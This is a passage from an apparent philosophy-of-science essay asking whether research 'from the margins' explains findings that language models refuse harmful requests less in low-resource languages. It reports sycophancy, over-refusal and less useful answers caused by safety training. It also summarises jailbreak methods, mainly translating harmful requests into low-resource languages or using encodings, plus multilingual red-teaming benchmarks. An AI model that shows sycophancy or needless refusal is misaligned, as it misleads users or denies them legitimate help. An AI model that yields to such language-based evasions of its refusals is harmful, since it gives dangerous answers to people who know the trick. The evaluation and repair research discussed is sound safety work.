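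Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. If they're right, the failure could still be confined to certain languages, because a model may need to know a language fairly well before safety examples in it have any effect. They tested this by repeating the imitation training on ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra pretraining on many languages. The share of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The gap between them stayed at 13.2 points, so the result gives little support to their explanation.

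Bad translations could also be responsible. Shen and colleagues used a fairly small translation program, and garbled Kamba or Igbo examples would teach a model very little, however much it had read in those languages. Most of the models' answers for low-resource languages were irrelevant, so the percentages for those languages are based on a minority of the responses.

### Repairs that carry over to other languages

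Later work has had more success by building on a model's existing refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English, then answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-word probabilities toward the teacher's. Nobody has to write Bengali refusals, because the teacher can already refuse in English.

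Qin and colleagues trained the models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. Llama-3-8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5 to 4.1 percent in Swahili and from 39.4 to 5.1 percent in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. Across all ten languages, it fell from 21.2 to 2.0 percent. If each language had a separate fault, training in other languages shouldn't have lowered the Swahili rate this much.

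Qwen-3-8B did much worse in Swahili, where the better of two training methods only reduced its failure rate from 94.9 to 63.8 percent. Unusable answers, which Qin and colleagues count as failures, made up 57.1 percentage points of the remaining failures, and unsafe answers made up 6.7. The model could reason its way to a safe response in English but couldn't write it in Swahili, and repairing the link to refusal evidently didn't teach it to.

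Shen and colleagues tried to build refusals in a model that had none, while Qin and colleagues extended refusals that already worked in English. This probably explains much of the difference between their results, though Qin and colleagues' models were also newer. This explanation fits the view that safety training gives a model a refusal mechanism that many languages can trigger, though English does so most easily.

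The local reading also predicts that a repair for other languages will do nothing for English. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this. It measures the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to a safe answer, minus the same average for an unsafe one. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 1.58 in English but only about 0.05 in Bengali and Swahili. The training pulls the difference in six other languages toward the English one and penalizes changes to the model's English activations.

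English answers still became safer. On MultiJail, Llama's failure rate in English fell from 14.6 to 2.2 percent, or from about 46 requests to 7. Gemma's fell from 2.5 to 0.6 percent, or from 8 requests to 2. Llama's failure rate on requests that mix several languages also fell, from 18.1 to 1.6 percent.

These gains might partly reflect over-refusal. Both teams checked that their models still did about as well on exam and arithmetic questions, but a model can pass those tests and still refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous. Aziz and colleagues' repair raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from about 10 to 13 percent.

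*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a parallel result for inputs that have nothing to do with language. It repaired the components that mattered most for safety in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialized components. Training against a single kind of attack helped only a little with other kinds. Training against a mixture raised one model's safety scores on three kinds of test from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99, on harmful requests that were new to it. One would expect this if different unfamiliar inputs exposed the same weakness.

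To connect this result with the language failures, someone would have to repair a model's refusals in a few languages and then test it on unfamiliar inputs in English, or do the reverse. None of these studies did that, although Zhao and colleagues' mixed-language test comes fairly close.

### Models that agree too readily

In the second stage of training, developers try to teach models refusal and to limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not the users are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages on 33 topics in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. If sycophancy also gets worse in low-resource languages, the problem extends beyond refusal training.

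Shah and colleagues gave each model a prompt with two prepared responses, a sycophantic one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated to which response the model assigned the higher probability per token, so the models didn't write anything themselves. They call a language "zero-shot" if it is almost absent from the usual data for the second stage of training. The table shows how often the sycophantic response was the more probable one.

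| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The increase was about the same for neutral topics, such as entertainment, as for safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities. In Qwen, for example, sycophancy rose 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues find this alarming because it means the models had no extra protection on the topics where it matters most.

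Guessing could explain some of the increase. A model that couldn't tell the two responses apart would prefer the sycophantic one about half the time, and most of the rates move toward 50 percent as the languages get rarer. Shah and colleagues say their method separates a model's preferences from its fluency, but while the model doesn't need to write well, it still has to understand what it reads. Guessing would also explain why the topic made so little difference. It doesn't easily explain why several models preferred the sycophantic response more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, unless the wording of the disagreeing responses was unusually improbable in those languages.

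The results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M support the view that the failure is confined to certain languages. Shah and colleagues attribute the models' good results in low-resource languages to training that specifically covered many of them. Sarvam-M was as resistant to sycophancy in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but it was among the worst in zero-shot languages, so whatever its developers did for the languages they covered did not carry over to the rest.

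Shah and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models split words into tokens. The more tokens a model needs per word, the more sycophantic it tends to be. But they counted words by the spaces between them, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words. This inflates the number of tokens per word for the languages with the worst results. The correlation may be real, but they are wrong to call it causal evidence.

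The narrowest version of the local reading is probably false, at least for small open models. Some of these models represent harm in languages where they seldom refuse, and repairs carry over to languages that weren't in the training data. Premise 3 is the broader claim that the weakness also affects unfamiliar inputs other than languages. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the same fault is responsible for both. If it is, researchers who care only about English have a reason to study failures in low-resource languages, though they might have found the fault without studying those languages.

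## Whether a marginalized starting point did the work

Premise 4 is that researchers found the language failures by starting from a marginalized position. A tester could have a program translate an English list of dangerous requests into Hausa, then count how many the model refuses. This uses Hausa as test input, and anyone with an English benchmark could do it without ever having thought about Hausa speakers. Another tester might spend time with Hausa speakers, learn that many of them ask chatbots about medicines sold in local markets, and check whether the answers are safe. This second tester takes a question from the speakers' lives, as Harding recommends.

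Studies often mix the two. Native speakers sometimes write new test items for harm categories taken from English-language research, and a researcher who starts from speakers' problems may still translate English items because translation is cheap. To judge premise 4, we need to know where a study's question came from as well as who wrote the test items.

### How the 2023 study came about

Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests from an English benchmark. They used a translation program to put the requests into twelve languages and GPT-4's answers back into English for labeling, so no step required anyone who spoke the languages. They chose the languages by how much data exists in each, while also trying to cover different regions and language families. The design did not consider how speakers of those languages use chatbots, so by this description the languages were test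 input.

The best-known result also describes an attacker's situation better than a speaker's. Its 79 percent figure combines the low-resource languages to model an attacker who can pick the most useful one for each request. Most speakers can't choose among these languages, so they face the failure rate for the one they use, and those rates ranged from 16 to 53 percent.

The paper's own framing supports the opposite conclusion. Its first claimed contribution is exposing "the harms of unequal valuation and unfair treatment of languages" in AI safety training. It notes that people already use models like GPT-4 to translate, teach and even help preserve languages, so testing safety only in English misses much of what the models are used for. It also asks future researchers to test with requests that speakers of low-resource languages have written themselves. This is close to asking for the kind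 of study that premise 4 describes, but it also concedes that the paper's own study was not one.

The team doesn't say in the paper's main text how it came to the question, but lead author Yong's other work gives some indication. Yong's CV (2024) lists the study under "Multilingual AI Safety", along with work on red-teaming Aya, a language model built for many languages. In a February 2024 summary of the study, Yong describes a research focus on "inclusive and responsible" work. The idea therefore probably came from a continuing interest in how AI serves people who don't use English, rather than from a security tester who happened to try a translation program.

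An interest in neglected languages is not yet a standpoint, though, and the published method includes none of the contact with speakers that Harding expects of outsiders. A concern with inequality may also have influenced the team's interpretation of the result more than its decision to run the test.

There is a good case that ordinary stress-testing would have found the same weakness. Earlier researchers had already tested whether models refuse requests written in codes and ciphers, and Yong and colleagues present their study as extending such tests to natural languages. They took their labeling scheme and their diagnosis, mismatched generalization, from that earlier work. They also write that people with bad intentions would have discovered the weakness eventually, given what was already published and how easy translation had become. They had a reason to make the discovery look inevitable,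 since that helps justify publishing it, but their claim is believable because two other groups reported similar findings shortly afterward.

Simultaneous discovery doesn't completely settle the question, because the groups may have had something in common. Wang and colleagues, for example, built most of their multilingual test from a Chinese one. Researchers who work in several languages may more readily think of testing a model in several. If so, the finding came from the edge of the safety field, but working at the edge of a research field is different from being marginalized in society. A well-paid engineer in Beijing or Paris could have had the same idea without belonging to a marginalized group or thinking much about one.

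A comparison within the study provides some better evidence for premise 4. Yong and colleagues also gave GPT-4 requests in an artificial encoding that had worked in earlier research, and it complied with only 0.2 percent of them. They suggest that OpenAI may have fixed that weakness. If so, ordinary stress-testing led the company to fix a weakness that interested mainly people who experiment with models, while one that speakers of low-resource languages could come across by typing normally remained. Someone who started from the speakers' situation would probably have fixed the language weakness first. But researchers had published the encoding weakness earlier, so OpenAI had more time to deal with it.

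The 2023 study fits premise 4 only loosely. Concern for speakers of other languages probably affected who ran the test, and may have led to the result some months sooner. But the test would have worked just as well for someone without that concern.

### Requests written in Nigeria

Faruna's benchmark changed the language and the style of the requests together. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating them. Its first set has 100 harmful requests from a widely used English benchmark, translated into seven African languages with their Western settings unchanged. For the second set, two native speakers adapted the same English requests to African settings, adding local names and institutions, and translators then put them into the seven languages. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 requests in English without seeing the English benchmark, and native speakers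 of each language translated them and adjusted the local details.

Every set therefore exists in both English and the African languages. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The first figure in each cell is for English and the second is the average for the seven African languages.

| Model | Original English benchmark | Adapted to African settings | Written in Nigeria |
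|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 / 2.9 | 7.0 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 / 4.4 | 11.0 / 7.9 | 19.8 / 12.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 / 32.1 | 17.0 / 37.7 | 22.7 / 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0 / 19.3 | 12.0 / 20.3 | 22.2 / 19.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 / 18.3 | 21.0 / 22.6 | 23.3 / 21.8 |

The English figures matter most for premise 4, because the language stays the same and only the content changes. DeepSeek-3.2 gave harmful answers to none of the original requests in English, but to 22.2 percent of the English requests written in Nigeria. Akinode and colleagues give this comparison for nine models, and all nine failed more often in English on both African sets than on the original set. Translating the original benchmark into other languages would not have revealed these failures, since they occur in English.

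The results also suggest that testing with only translated items exaggerates the effect of language. DeepSeek did far worse in African languages than in English on the original benchmark, but slightly worse in English on the requests written in Nigeria. Claude Opus 4.8 was also less likely to give a harmful answer in the African languages than in English on both African sets, though some of that difference comes from answers that missed the point.

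It is less certain how much of the increase comes from local knowledge. Akinode and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter the Nigerian requests and dropped those it easily refused. This raises GPT-5.2's failure rate, and probably that of other models that refuse similar requests. The 9.3 percent therefore doesn't measure how GPT-5.2 would respond to unfiltered requests from Nigerian testers.

They describe no such filter for the adapted requests, on which GPT-5.2's failure rate in English still rose from 1 to 7 percent. But the adapted requests contain more detail than the originals, and some may be less harmful. For instance, one original request asks for help with cheating in exams, while its adapted version asks how schools in a particular country cheat, which a journalist might also want to know. A useful control would be a version with the same amount of detail about Canada or Belgium. If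 that version also produced more failures, the reason would be that specific requests get past refusal training more easily than vague ones, not that the requests were set in Africa.

Another weakness of the figures for African languages is that they rely on GPT-4.1 to classify answers as harmful, refusals or neither. Three native speakers of each language checked a sample of 1,500 answers in six languages, and GPT-4.1's labels matched their majority verdict only 65 percent of the time, ranging from 57 percent in Amharic to 80 percent in Swahili. The check didn't cover English, where GPT-4.1 was presumably more reliable.

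Gaikwad argued that an English-centered list leaves out whole categories of harm. The Nigerian writers covered local government, regional conflicts and social harms specific to their surroundings, none of which the original benchmark covered. Yet Akinode and colleagues sorted all the writers' requests into the original benchmark's ten categories. This suggests that gaps within categories are more common than missing categories. For example, a benchmark can include election fraud without including any question that reflects how people rig elections in a particular place. The sorting doesn't prove that the list was complete, though, because categories such as fraud and disinformation are broad enough to hold almost anything.

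It's also unclear whether the requests started from marginalized lives. The Nigerian writers were trying to get harmful answers out of a model, and Akinode and colleagues say the aim was to find the requests most likely to succeed. The writers were therefore working as attackers with local knowledge. A prosperous Lagos fraudster would know much of what the people he cheats know, and perhaps more. The study is good evidence for Gaikwad's claim that testers from other places find different faults, but weaker evidence for the claim about starting from the margins.

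### Local slurs and Albanian prompts

Slurs are the simplest example of what translation misses. A program that translates an English test into another language will roughly carry over the English insults, but it can't add insults that exist only in the other language. The problem is especially clear in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore, because it borrows from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil, and its online vocabulary changes quickly.

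Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, worked from what people in Singapore had actually written, on a local forum and on Reddit. They turned these texts into prompts and gave them to SEA-LION, a model adapted for Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training. It gave toxic responses to 50.5 percent of the toxic prompts. They then trained it on examples of safe responses, which GPT-4o had written with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms. The best version gave toxic responses 8.7 percent of the time and wrongly refused only 1 percent of the harmless prompts. (The abstract speaks of a 99 percent reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5 to 8.7 is a reduction of about 83 percent.)

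The training also reduced toxic responses on ToxiGen, a set of English statements about minority groups, from 19.5 to 5.9 percent. Premise 3 predicts this kind of benefit to English. But SEA-LION had so little safety training to begin with that almost any sensible examples might have helped.

Lim and colleagues didn't run a translated test for comparison, so they haven't measured how many failures such a test would have missed. Their study also shows that people can have local knowledge without being marginalized. Most of the team worked for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and knew which words were insulting because they lived there. A government office in one of the world's richest countries is not an obvious example of the margins. The training data puts Singlish speakers at a disadvantage, but that doesn't make them an oppressed group in Singapore.

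Having native speakers write the items doesn't guarantee local content either. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, but its 11 categories come from risks that the safety literature recognizes. The prompts are also in standard Albanian, without dialect or the slang of particular communities. Zaghouani and colleagues call this a significant gap, because people often express local forms of harm in slang. They haven't tested a model with the prompts, so the dataset doesn't yet show whether native writing exposes failures that translation would miss.

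One design decision comes close to Harding's method. For self-harm, health and education, the prompts take the perspective of a young or vulnerable user instead of someone with bad intentions. The education prompts include the pressures on students, which a tester thinking only about misuse would have little reason to cover. An English-language developer could make the same choice, since it doesn't depend on writing in Albanian.

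Skilled people may add something besides local knowledge. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that human testers exposed failures in 75.8 percent of conversations across English and four African languages, compared with 59.8 percent for automated translation. The testers also did better in English, so their advantage isn't limited to marginalized languages.

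### Questions that begin with the speaker

Someone translating an AI safety poster into Hausa for schools in northern Nigeria soon runs into missing vocabulary. Hausa has more than 60 million native speakers and an old literary tradition, but it has no single word for "deepfake", so the translator has to describe altered recordings that show people doing things they never did. It also has no established equivalent for "prompt" in its AI sense, which makes warnings that rely on the word harder to convey. Translating the poster can raise questions that nobody would get from an English benchmark, such as whether Hausa speakers can understand a model's safety warnings, though the difficulty doesn't show that any model has failed.

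Public health provides a more serious example. Vaccination campaigns in northern Nigeria depend on trust that health workers have built largely in Hausa. Someone who starts there will want to know whether a chatbot repeats vaccine rumors in Hausa, and whether outbreak responders would notice false messages spreading in the language. These are safety questions, and developers have reason to care about the answers whether or not they care about including Hausa speakers in their field. So far, though, this example only gives a reason to run the tests and doesn't report any results.

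Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, proposes that governments, research organizations and companies do this kind of work across Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Okolo wants researchers to observe how communities use AI and to design studies with them, because current approaches to safety often overlook these communities' experience. This proposes premise 4 as a program for future work. Okolo provides no measurements showing that the program would outperform a well-designed search by outsiders, and defends it partly on grounds of fairness, which the five-premise argument sets aside.

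Measurements of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions, best capture something speakers would notice. People often ask about medicines, crime or sex for legitimate reasons, and they notice when a model turns them down. Ordinary people rarely ask a chatbot for help with a terrorist attack, so daily life gives them little evidence about whether it would refuse. If marginalized lives are a good source of questions about refusal training, we should expect to see that in over-refusal.

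Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured what safety training costs such people. They compared four open models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. For a language L, the cost is

cost(L) = the share of comparisons in which the copy without refusals gave the more helpful answer

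The extra cost of using language L instead of English is then cost(L) − cost(English). Both versions have roughly the same command of the language, so this difference should mostly exclude the model's general weakness in, for example, Thai or Arabic.

In most cases, the training reduced helpfulness more for users of the five other languages than for users of English. The difference was clearest in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and weaker in Llama 3.3. Many users of the other languages also got less protection from the training. Even in Chinese, where safety improved about as much as in English, most of the models lost more helpfulness than they did in English.

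Yoon and colleagues also found a loss of usefulness that counting refusals would miss. On the hardest of their three question sets, refusals explained most of the extra loss. On the other two, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than their copies, but their answers were often less useful, with less practical detail and narrower coverage. A user who gets a less useful answer may never learn that the model could have given a better one. Three native speakers, of English, Korean and Chinese, checked some of the comparisons. When neither the speaker nor GPT-5-mini called a tie, they picked the same answer 88 to 93 percent of the time.

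Qwen3 showed the reverse. Its loss of helpfulness was 57 percent in English and averaged 48 percent in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to its safety training having less effect outside English, which reduces both the loss of helpfulness and the protection users get. They found the same pattern when they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, adding English safety examples to only one. So speakers of other languages don't always face more over-refusal; it depends on whether a model's safety training takes effect in their language.

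GPT-4o translated all of this study's questions from English benchmarks, so its findings didn't require tests written by native speakers. The advance came from asking what a person with a legitimate question loses. OpenAI had asked a version of that question when it checked GPT-4 for over-refusal, so the question isn't exclusive to the margins. Yoon and colleagues extended it to other languages and to answers that are worse but not refusals. Their study therefore supports taking questions from users' lives, but it doesn't particularly support the view that speakers must write the test items.

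Translated questions could still miss some over-refusal, because the English benchmarks contain things that sound dangerous in English. A model might needlessly refuse a question that mentions a Hausa idiom, a local remedy or the name of a political movement, and no English list would include these. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in a way that allows a comparison with translated questions.

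### Whether the method applies to a technical object

A more basic objection to premise 4 would apply even to a study full of native speakers. Standpoint theory is most convincing about social relations. A woman who does the cleaning has evidence about who cleans, and a wheelchair user has evidence about stairs. On this view, nothing in a Hausa speaker's life gives special insight into why a model's activations fail to trigger a refusal, because that is an engineering problem, not a sociological one.

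Harding considers a similar objection about the natural sciences. She grants that trees, rocks and electrons don't think, so what they are doesn't depend on what they believe about themselves. But she argues that by the time scientists study any of them, the wider culture has already given it a meaning and earlier scientists have decided how to describe it. Present scientists also interact with it in ways that reflect their attitudes. She concludes that the objects of natural and social science aren't so different in this respect.

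This is an incomplete defense of premise 4. Harding gives a reason to think that shared assumptions can enter physics as well as sociology, but it doesn't follow that marginalized people are well placed to find them. The evidence, friction and incentives that Tilton describes come from contact with the source of the harm, and few people have that sort of contact with the things physicists study, such as electrons.

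But refusal training is much closer to social life than an electron is. People decided which requests a model should refuse, and other people ranked its answers. Even the measurements inside the model depend on such decisions, because Aziz and colleagues could calculate their harmfulness direction only after someone had sorted requests into harmful and harmless. Speakers who use a chatbot can also learn from experience that it refuses reasonable questions or gives dangerous advice, though not what in its layers is responsible.

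This fits Harding's division between finding problems and solving them. Standpoint theory can help decide what counts as harm, whose requests to test and which failures to repair first. It is little help in deciding whether a better classifier or more Khmer text would fix the problem. The 2023 finding is partly technical, which is a difficulty for premise 4. A team that took its definition of harm from an English list, and wanted to know only whether refusals carried over to other languages, could run the whole study without settling any of the social questions.

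Another objection is that marginalization itself isn't why marginalized people often know more. They tend to have more relevant experience and stronger motives to understand what is happening to them. Other people can get the same evidence and develop the same motives, so on this view the advantage is real but depends on circumstances. A developer can pay for tests in Hausa, study complaints from Hausa speakers and give a manager a bonus for reducing them. The company might then have nothing left to learn from the speakers' situation.

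There may be an exception for claims whose truth depends partly on someone's experience. Whether an answer is humiliating, for example, depends partly on how it feels to the people it describes, and a developer can't establish that without them. But when a model fails to refuse a request for weapons, the harm doesn't depend on how anyone experiences the answer.

Many defenders of standpoint theory can accept most of this. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* agrees with Tilton that outsiders can reach marginalized standpoints, but allows that marginalization brings some advantages of its own. The blog post from Cardiff University treats social position as only a proxy for experience and motive.

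The conclusion about AI safety needs only a contingent advantage. If speakers of low-resource languages usually have the evidence first, starting from their situation is a sensible way to get it, just as a mechanic starts by asking the driver what sounds wrong, even though taking the whole car apart could also reveal the fault. However, a contingent advantage also makes the method easier to replace. A developer that collects complaints in every language and acts on them has most of what the method was meant to provide, and it may have achieved this through good customer service alone.

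Premise 4 therefore gets more support from the later research than from GPT-4's 79 percent, the result that made the language failures famous. The stronger evidence is the Nigerian requests that exposed failures in English and the thin answers that counting refusals would miss. But the Nigerian requests mostly show the value of local knowledge, and the thin answers were found with a translated test. For a clean example, researchers would have to start with a question from the lives of people who are badly served, give outsiders the same time and money to look for faults in their own way, and see what the outsiders miss.

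## How much one case can show about a research method

According to Premise 5, the language failures are a fair guide to what more research from the margins would find. Philosophers have long debated a similar claim. Pinnick (2008), in *Science Education for Women*, objects that standpoint theorists have promised better science for decades without checking whether their method produces it.

Pinnick agrees that shutting women out probably harms science. She says this is a factual claim, as is the bolder claim that a women's standpoint produces better results. She would expect to see experimental designs, long-term studies and revised hypotheses by now. She knows of only one study that comes close to a test, published by Sonnert and Holton in 1995, and they stressed that they had not shown any causal connection between gender and science.

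She had drawn a milder conclusion in *The Failed Feminist Challenge to 'Fundamental Epistemology'* (2005), that we should stay agnostic because there are no data either way. By 2008 she was calling the theory indefensible. Missing data justify agnosticism, but she needs her other arguments to show that the theory is indefensible. One is that the theory defeats itself, because if everyone accepted it, women would no longer be marginalized and would lose their supposed advantage. But a method can use up its own opportunities without being inconsistent. If a company fixed its refusals in Hausa, testing Hausa again would teach it less, but the first test would still have been useful.

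Pinnick also insists that standpoint theory is about the results of research, not just the choice of problems. The argument about AI safety is about the choice of problems, so part of her criticism doesn't apply to it. Her demand for evidence still does, because we can judge a source of questions only by what the questions lead to. Harding takes it as a "surprising fact" that politically guided research has given less distorted results than research meant to be neutral, and asks how to explain it, but Pinnick replies that nobody has shown this to be true.

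### The replies, and the appeal of the language case

Wylie's answer to Pinnick is the best one. She argues that there have been too many successes to ignore. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, feminists exposed errors in one field after another. The psychologist Carol Gilligan pointed out that Lawrence Kohlberg based his stages of moral development on interviews with boys, then treated girls who didn't fit as slow to mature. The historian Joan Kelly-Gadol argued that women lost power during the Renaissance, which casts doubt on dividing European history into periods by how men were doing. Wylie asks why it was women, and most often feminists, who noticed these errors.

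A list of successes can't answer Pinnick by itself, since Wylie chose the examples because they were successes. Women were also entering many of these fields in large numbers, and new people tend to bring new questions. Wylie's research on archaeology is more informative because the change came late in that field. Archaeologists became interested in gender only in the mid-1980s, and their first major publications on it came 25 to 30 years after feminist research had taken shape in history and cultural anthropology.

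Wylie surveyed the participants in the first major international conference on the archaeology of gender, held in Calgary in 1989, expecting to find that feminist scholarship had inspired them. Women gave 80 percent of the presentations, although they made up only 36 percent of the Society for American Archaeology. Yet more than half of the women who answered said they were not feminists, and few participants had studied feminist scholarship. Most of the women belonged to the first generation of women to enter archaeology in large numbers. Wylie hypothesizes that being a woman in a male profession had made them notice its assumptions about gender, without any political theory.

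The delay supports this hypothesis. Feminist ideas had been available for years in neighboring fields, but archaeologists did little with them until many more women had joined. Still, Wylie surveyed only people who came to the conference, so we can't tell how they differed from those who stayed away. The result is also better evidence for the influence of social position than for that of a standpoint, which requires critical work that most of these archaeologists had not done.

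Other philosophers have tried to make the theory's claims precise enough to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* mentions Miriam Solomon's suggestion that reaching a feminist standpoint involves traits that psychologists associate with creative thinking. It also credits feminist researchers with better theories of why women are underrepresented in science. Pinnick considered defenses by Sharon Crasnow and Kristina Rolin and thought neither had made progress in testing the main factual claims.

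The language failures look more like the evidence Pinnick wanted. Researchers can count refusals and judge them by the developer's own standard, whereas historians may never agree on whether a new account of the Renaissance is an improvement. The case also comes from engineering, which helps answer the objection that the method works only on social subjects. But it is still only an example, however well measured, and Pinnick complained that the theory had little besides examples.

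### Counting only the successes

People discuss the language failures because the tests found something important. Nobody has counted how many inquiries from the margins found only local faults, or found nothing and went unpublished, or how many general faults were found from the center. At least one was found from the center, because Yong and colleagues took their diagnosis of mismatched generalization from earlier research on refusals trained in English, which had nothing to do with marginalized people.

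An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Say that research from the margins "has an edge" if it exposes general faults more often than ordinary testing does for the same effort, and suppose someone gives this a probability of 0.30. Suppose also that a case as striking as the language failures would turn up with probability 0.9 if the method has an edge, and 0.6 if it has none. The second figure is high because people try many things, and one of them only has to succeed once to become a famous example. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method has an edge is now

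(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The case has raised the probability by 9 points, and the method is still more likely than not to have no edge.

The figures 0.9 and 0.6 are compatible with a large difference between the methods. For example, 20 inquiries from the margins might each have an 11 percent chance of exposing a general fault if the method is better than ordinary testing, and a 4.5 percent chance if it isn't. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 0.90, in the first case and 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 0.60, in the second. So a method could be more than twice as productive as ordinary testing, and one reported success would be only weak evidence of that.

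The full record would be much more useful. If we know only that at least one of the 20 inquiries succeeded, the probability that the method has an edge rises from 0.30 to 0.39, as before. If we had picked one inquiry in advance and it succeeded, the probability would rise to about 0.51. If we checked all 20 and found three successes, it would rise to about 0.65. But if we found exactly one, it would fall to about 0.22, because a method with an edge should have produced about two. Without the record, we can't tell whether the famous success is a sign that the method works well or the only success from a lot of effort.

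Missing records can also hide successes. Wylie describes Joan Gero's study of research on the earliest peoples of the Americas, whom archaeologists had long regarded as specialized hunters of mammoth and bison. Men in the field mostly studied hunting weapons and butchering, while women mostly studied wear and residues on simpler stone tools. The women's results showed that these people had foraged for many kinds of food, which undermined the field's central question of what became of the hunters once the mammoths died out. Their colleagues largely overlooked this evidence, and cited women less than men unless the women published with a male co-author. If the same happens in AI safety, overlooked workshop papers on single languages may already describe some general faults.

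Someone could make a rough count from the nearly 300 papers in Yong and colleagues' survey, which were chosen without regard to whether their results became famous. One reader could use only the introductions to classify where each question came from, and another could use only the results to judge whether the fault was general. This would remove part of the selection problem, but the count would still miss researchers who found nothing and never wrote a paper. Studies like the 2023 test of GPT-4, which mixed concern for speakers with an attacker's method, would also be hard to classify.

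### What the same money could buy

The conclusion is only that research from the margins should get a share of the field's effort. To justify that share, it has to achieve more than the same effort would elsewhere, but it doesn't have to be more productive on average. In another invented example, a team has 100 weeks to look for faults. Automated search would find 45 in the first 90 weeks but only one in the last ten, because by then it would have nearly exhausted its list. The team would find two by spending ten weeks with Hausa speakers. If the faults are equally important, the team should spend the last ten weeks with the speakers, even though automated search finds more than twice as many faults per week overall.

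Automated search would very likely have found the language failures in 2023 if someone had set it to vary the language, since Yong and colleagues' test needed no speakers of those languages. A program can repeat every request many times and catch unsafe answers that appear only occasionally. But automated search would probably have missed the English failures that Akinode and colleagues exposed with requests written in Nigeria, unless someone had put similar requests on its list. It also needs an automated judge, which in their study often disagreed with native speakers.

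Testers could also sample unfamiliar inputs systematically. They would list the ways an input can differ from the safety training data, such as language, dialect, length and subject, and test a random selection from every part of the list. Language would be an obvious entry, so they would also have found the 2023 failures this way. Because they would record the parts where nothing went wrong, they could calculate a proper failure rate, which they can't do from a collection of striking cases. But they can't sample a kind of difference that nobody has listed. They would also need to decide what counts as a failure. If they counted only refusals, they would miss the thin, unhelpful answers that Yoon and colleagues found.

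Helen Longino's account of objectivity suggests funding critics instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she considers a research community objective if it has public venues for criticism, changes its theories in response, judges them by publicly recognized standards, and treats its members as intellectual equals. The community should hear criticism from all points of view, and Longino doesn't rank marginalized people's views above the rest. The discovery of safety failures in low-resource languages fits her account well. Outside academics published a criticism, judged the model by a standard its developer accepted, and soon had support from other groups. However, developers were slow to change their practice, so the case was weakest on her requirement that a community respond to criticism.

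A more varied set of critics would also find faults that have nothing to do with marginalized people, such as those a cryptographer or a tax lawyer would notice. It could still miss an assumption that suits every critic in it. Standpoint theorists would look for people whom that assumption serves badly. Intemann's *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010) identifies the kind of diversity that helps a scientific community as one of the few real disagreements left between standpoint theorists and feminist empiricists such as Longino. They also disagree about the role of ethical and political values. Intemann thinks the empiricists have much to learn from standpoint theory on both points, and proposes merging the two views.

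Pinnick would rather give women equal access to science and drop the theory about their standpoint. In AI safety, the equivalent might be for conferences to judge papers on Hausa or Khmer as favorably as papers on English. Yong and colleagues suspect that they don't. This change would take little effort, and Wylie's survey suggests that a field's questions can change once enough new people join it. But the women in Gero's study had already joined their field, and their colleagues still overlooked their findings.

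Automated search or systematic sampling would probably work better for finding a fault like the one found in 2023, since both take little effort and neither depends on someone thinking of the right language. Research from the margins is more likely to help where the other methods depend on a list written by a person. A sensible team would ask badly served speakers what belongs on the list, then use a program to test those items at scale.

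### Choosing among the margins

A developer who wants to start from the margins has to choose which ones. There are more than 7,000 languages, and speakers of the same language differ in wealth, sex, religion and other ways. Bat-Ami Bar On discussed this problem in a 1993 essay, *Marginality and Epistemic Privilege*. If one marginalized group knows best, someone has to say which, and if all of them are equally well placed, the claim that they know better gives a researcher little guidance.

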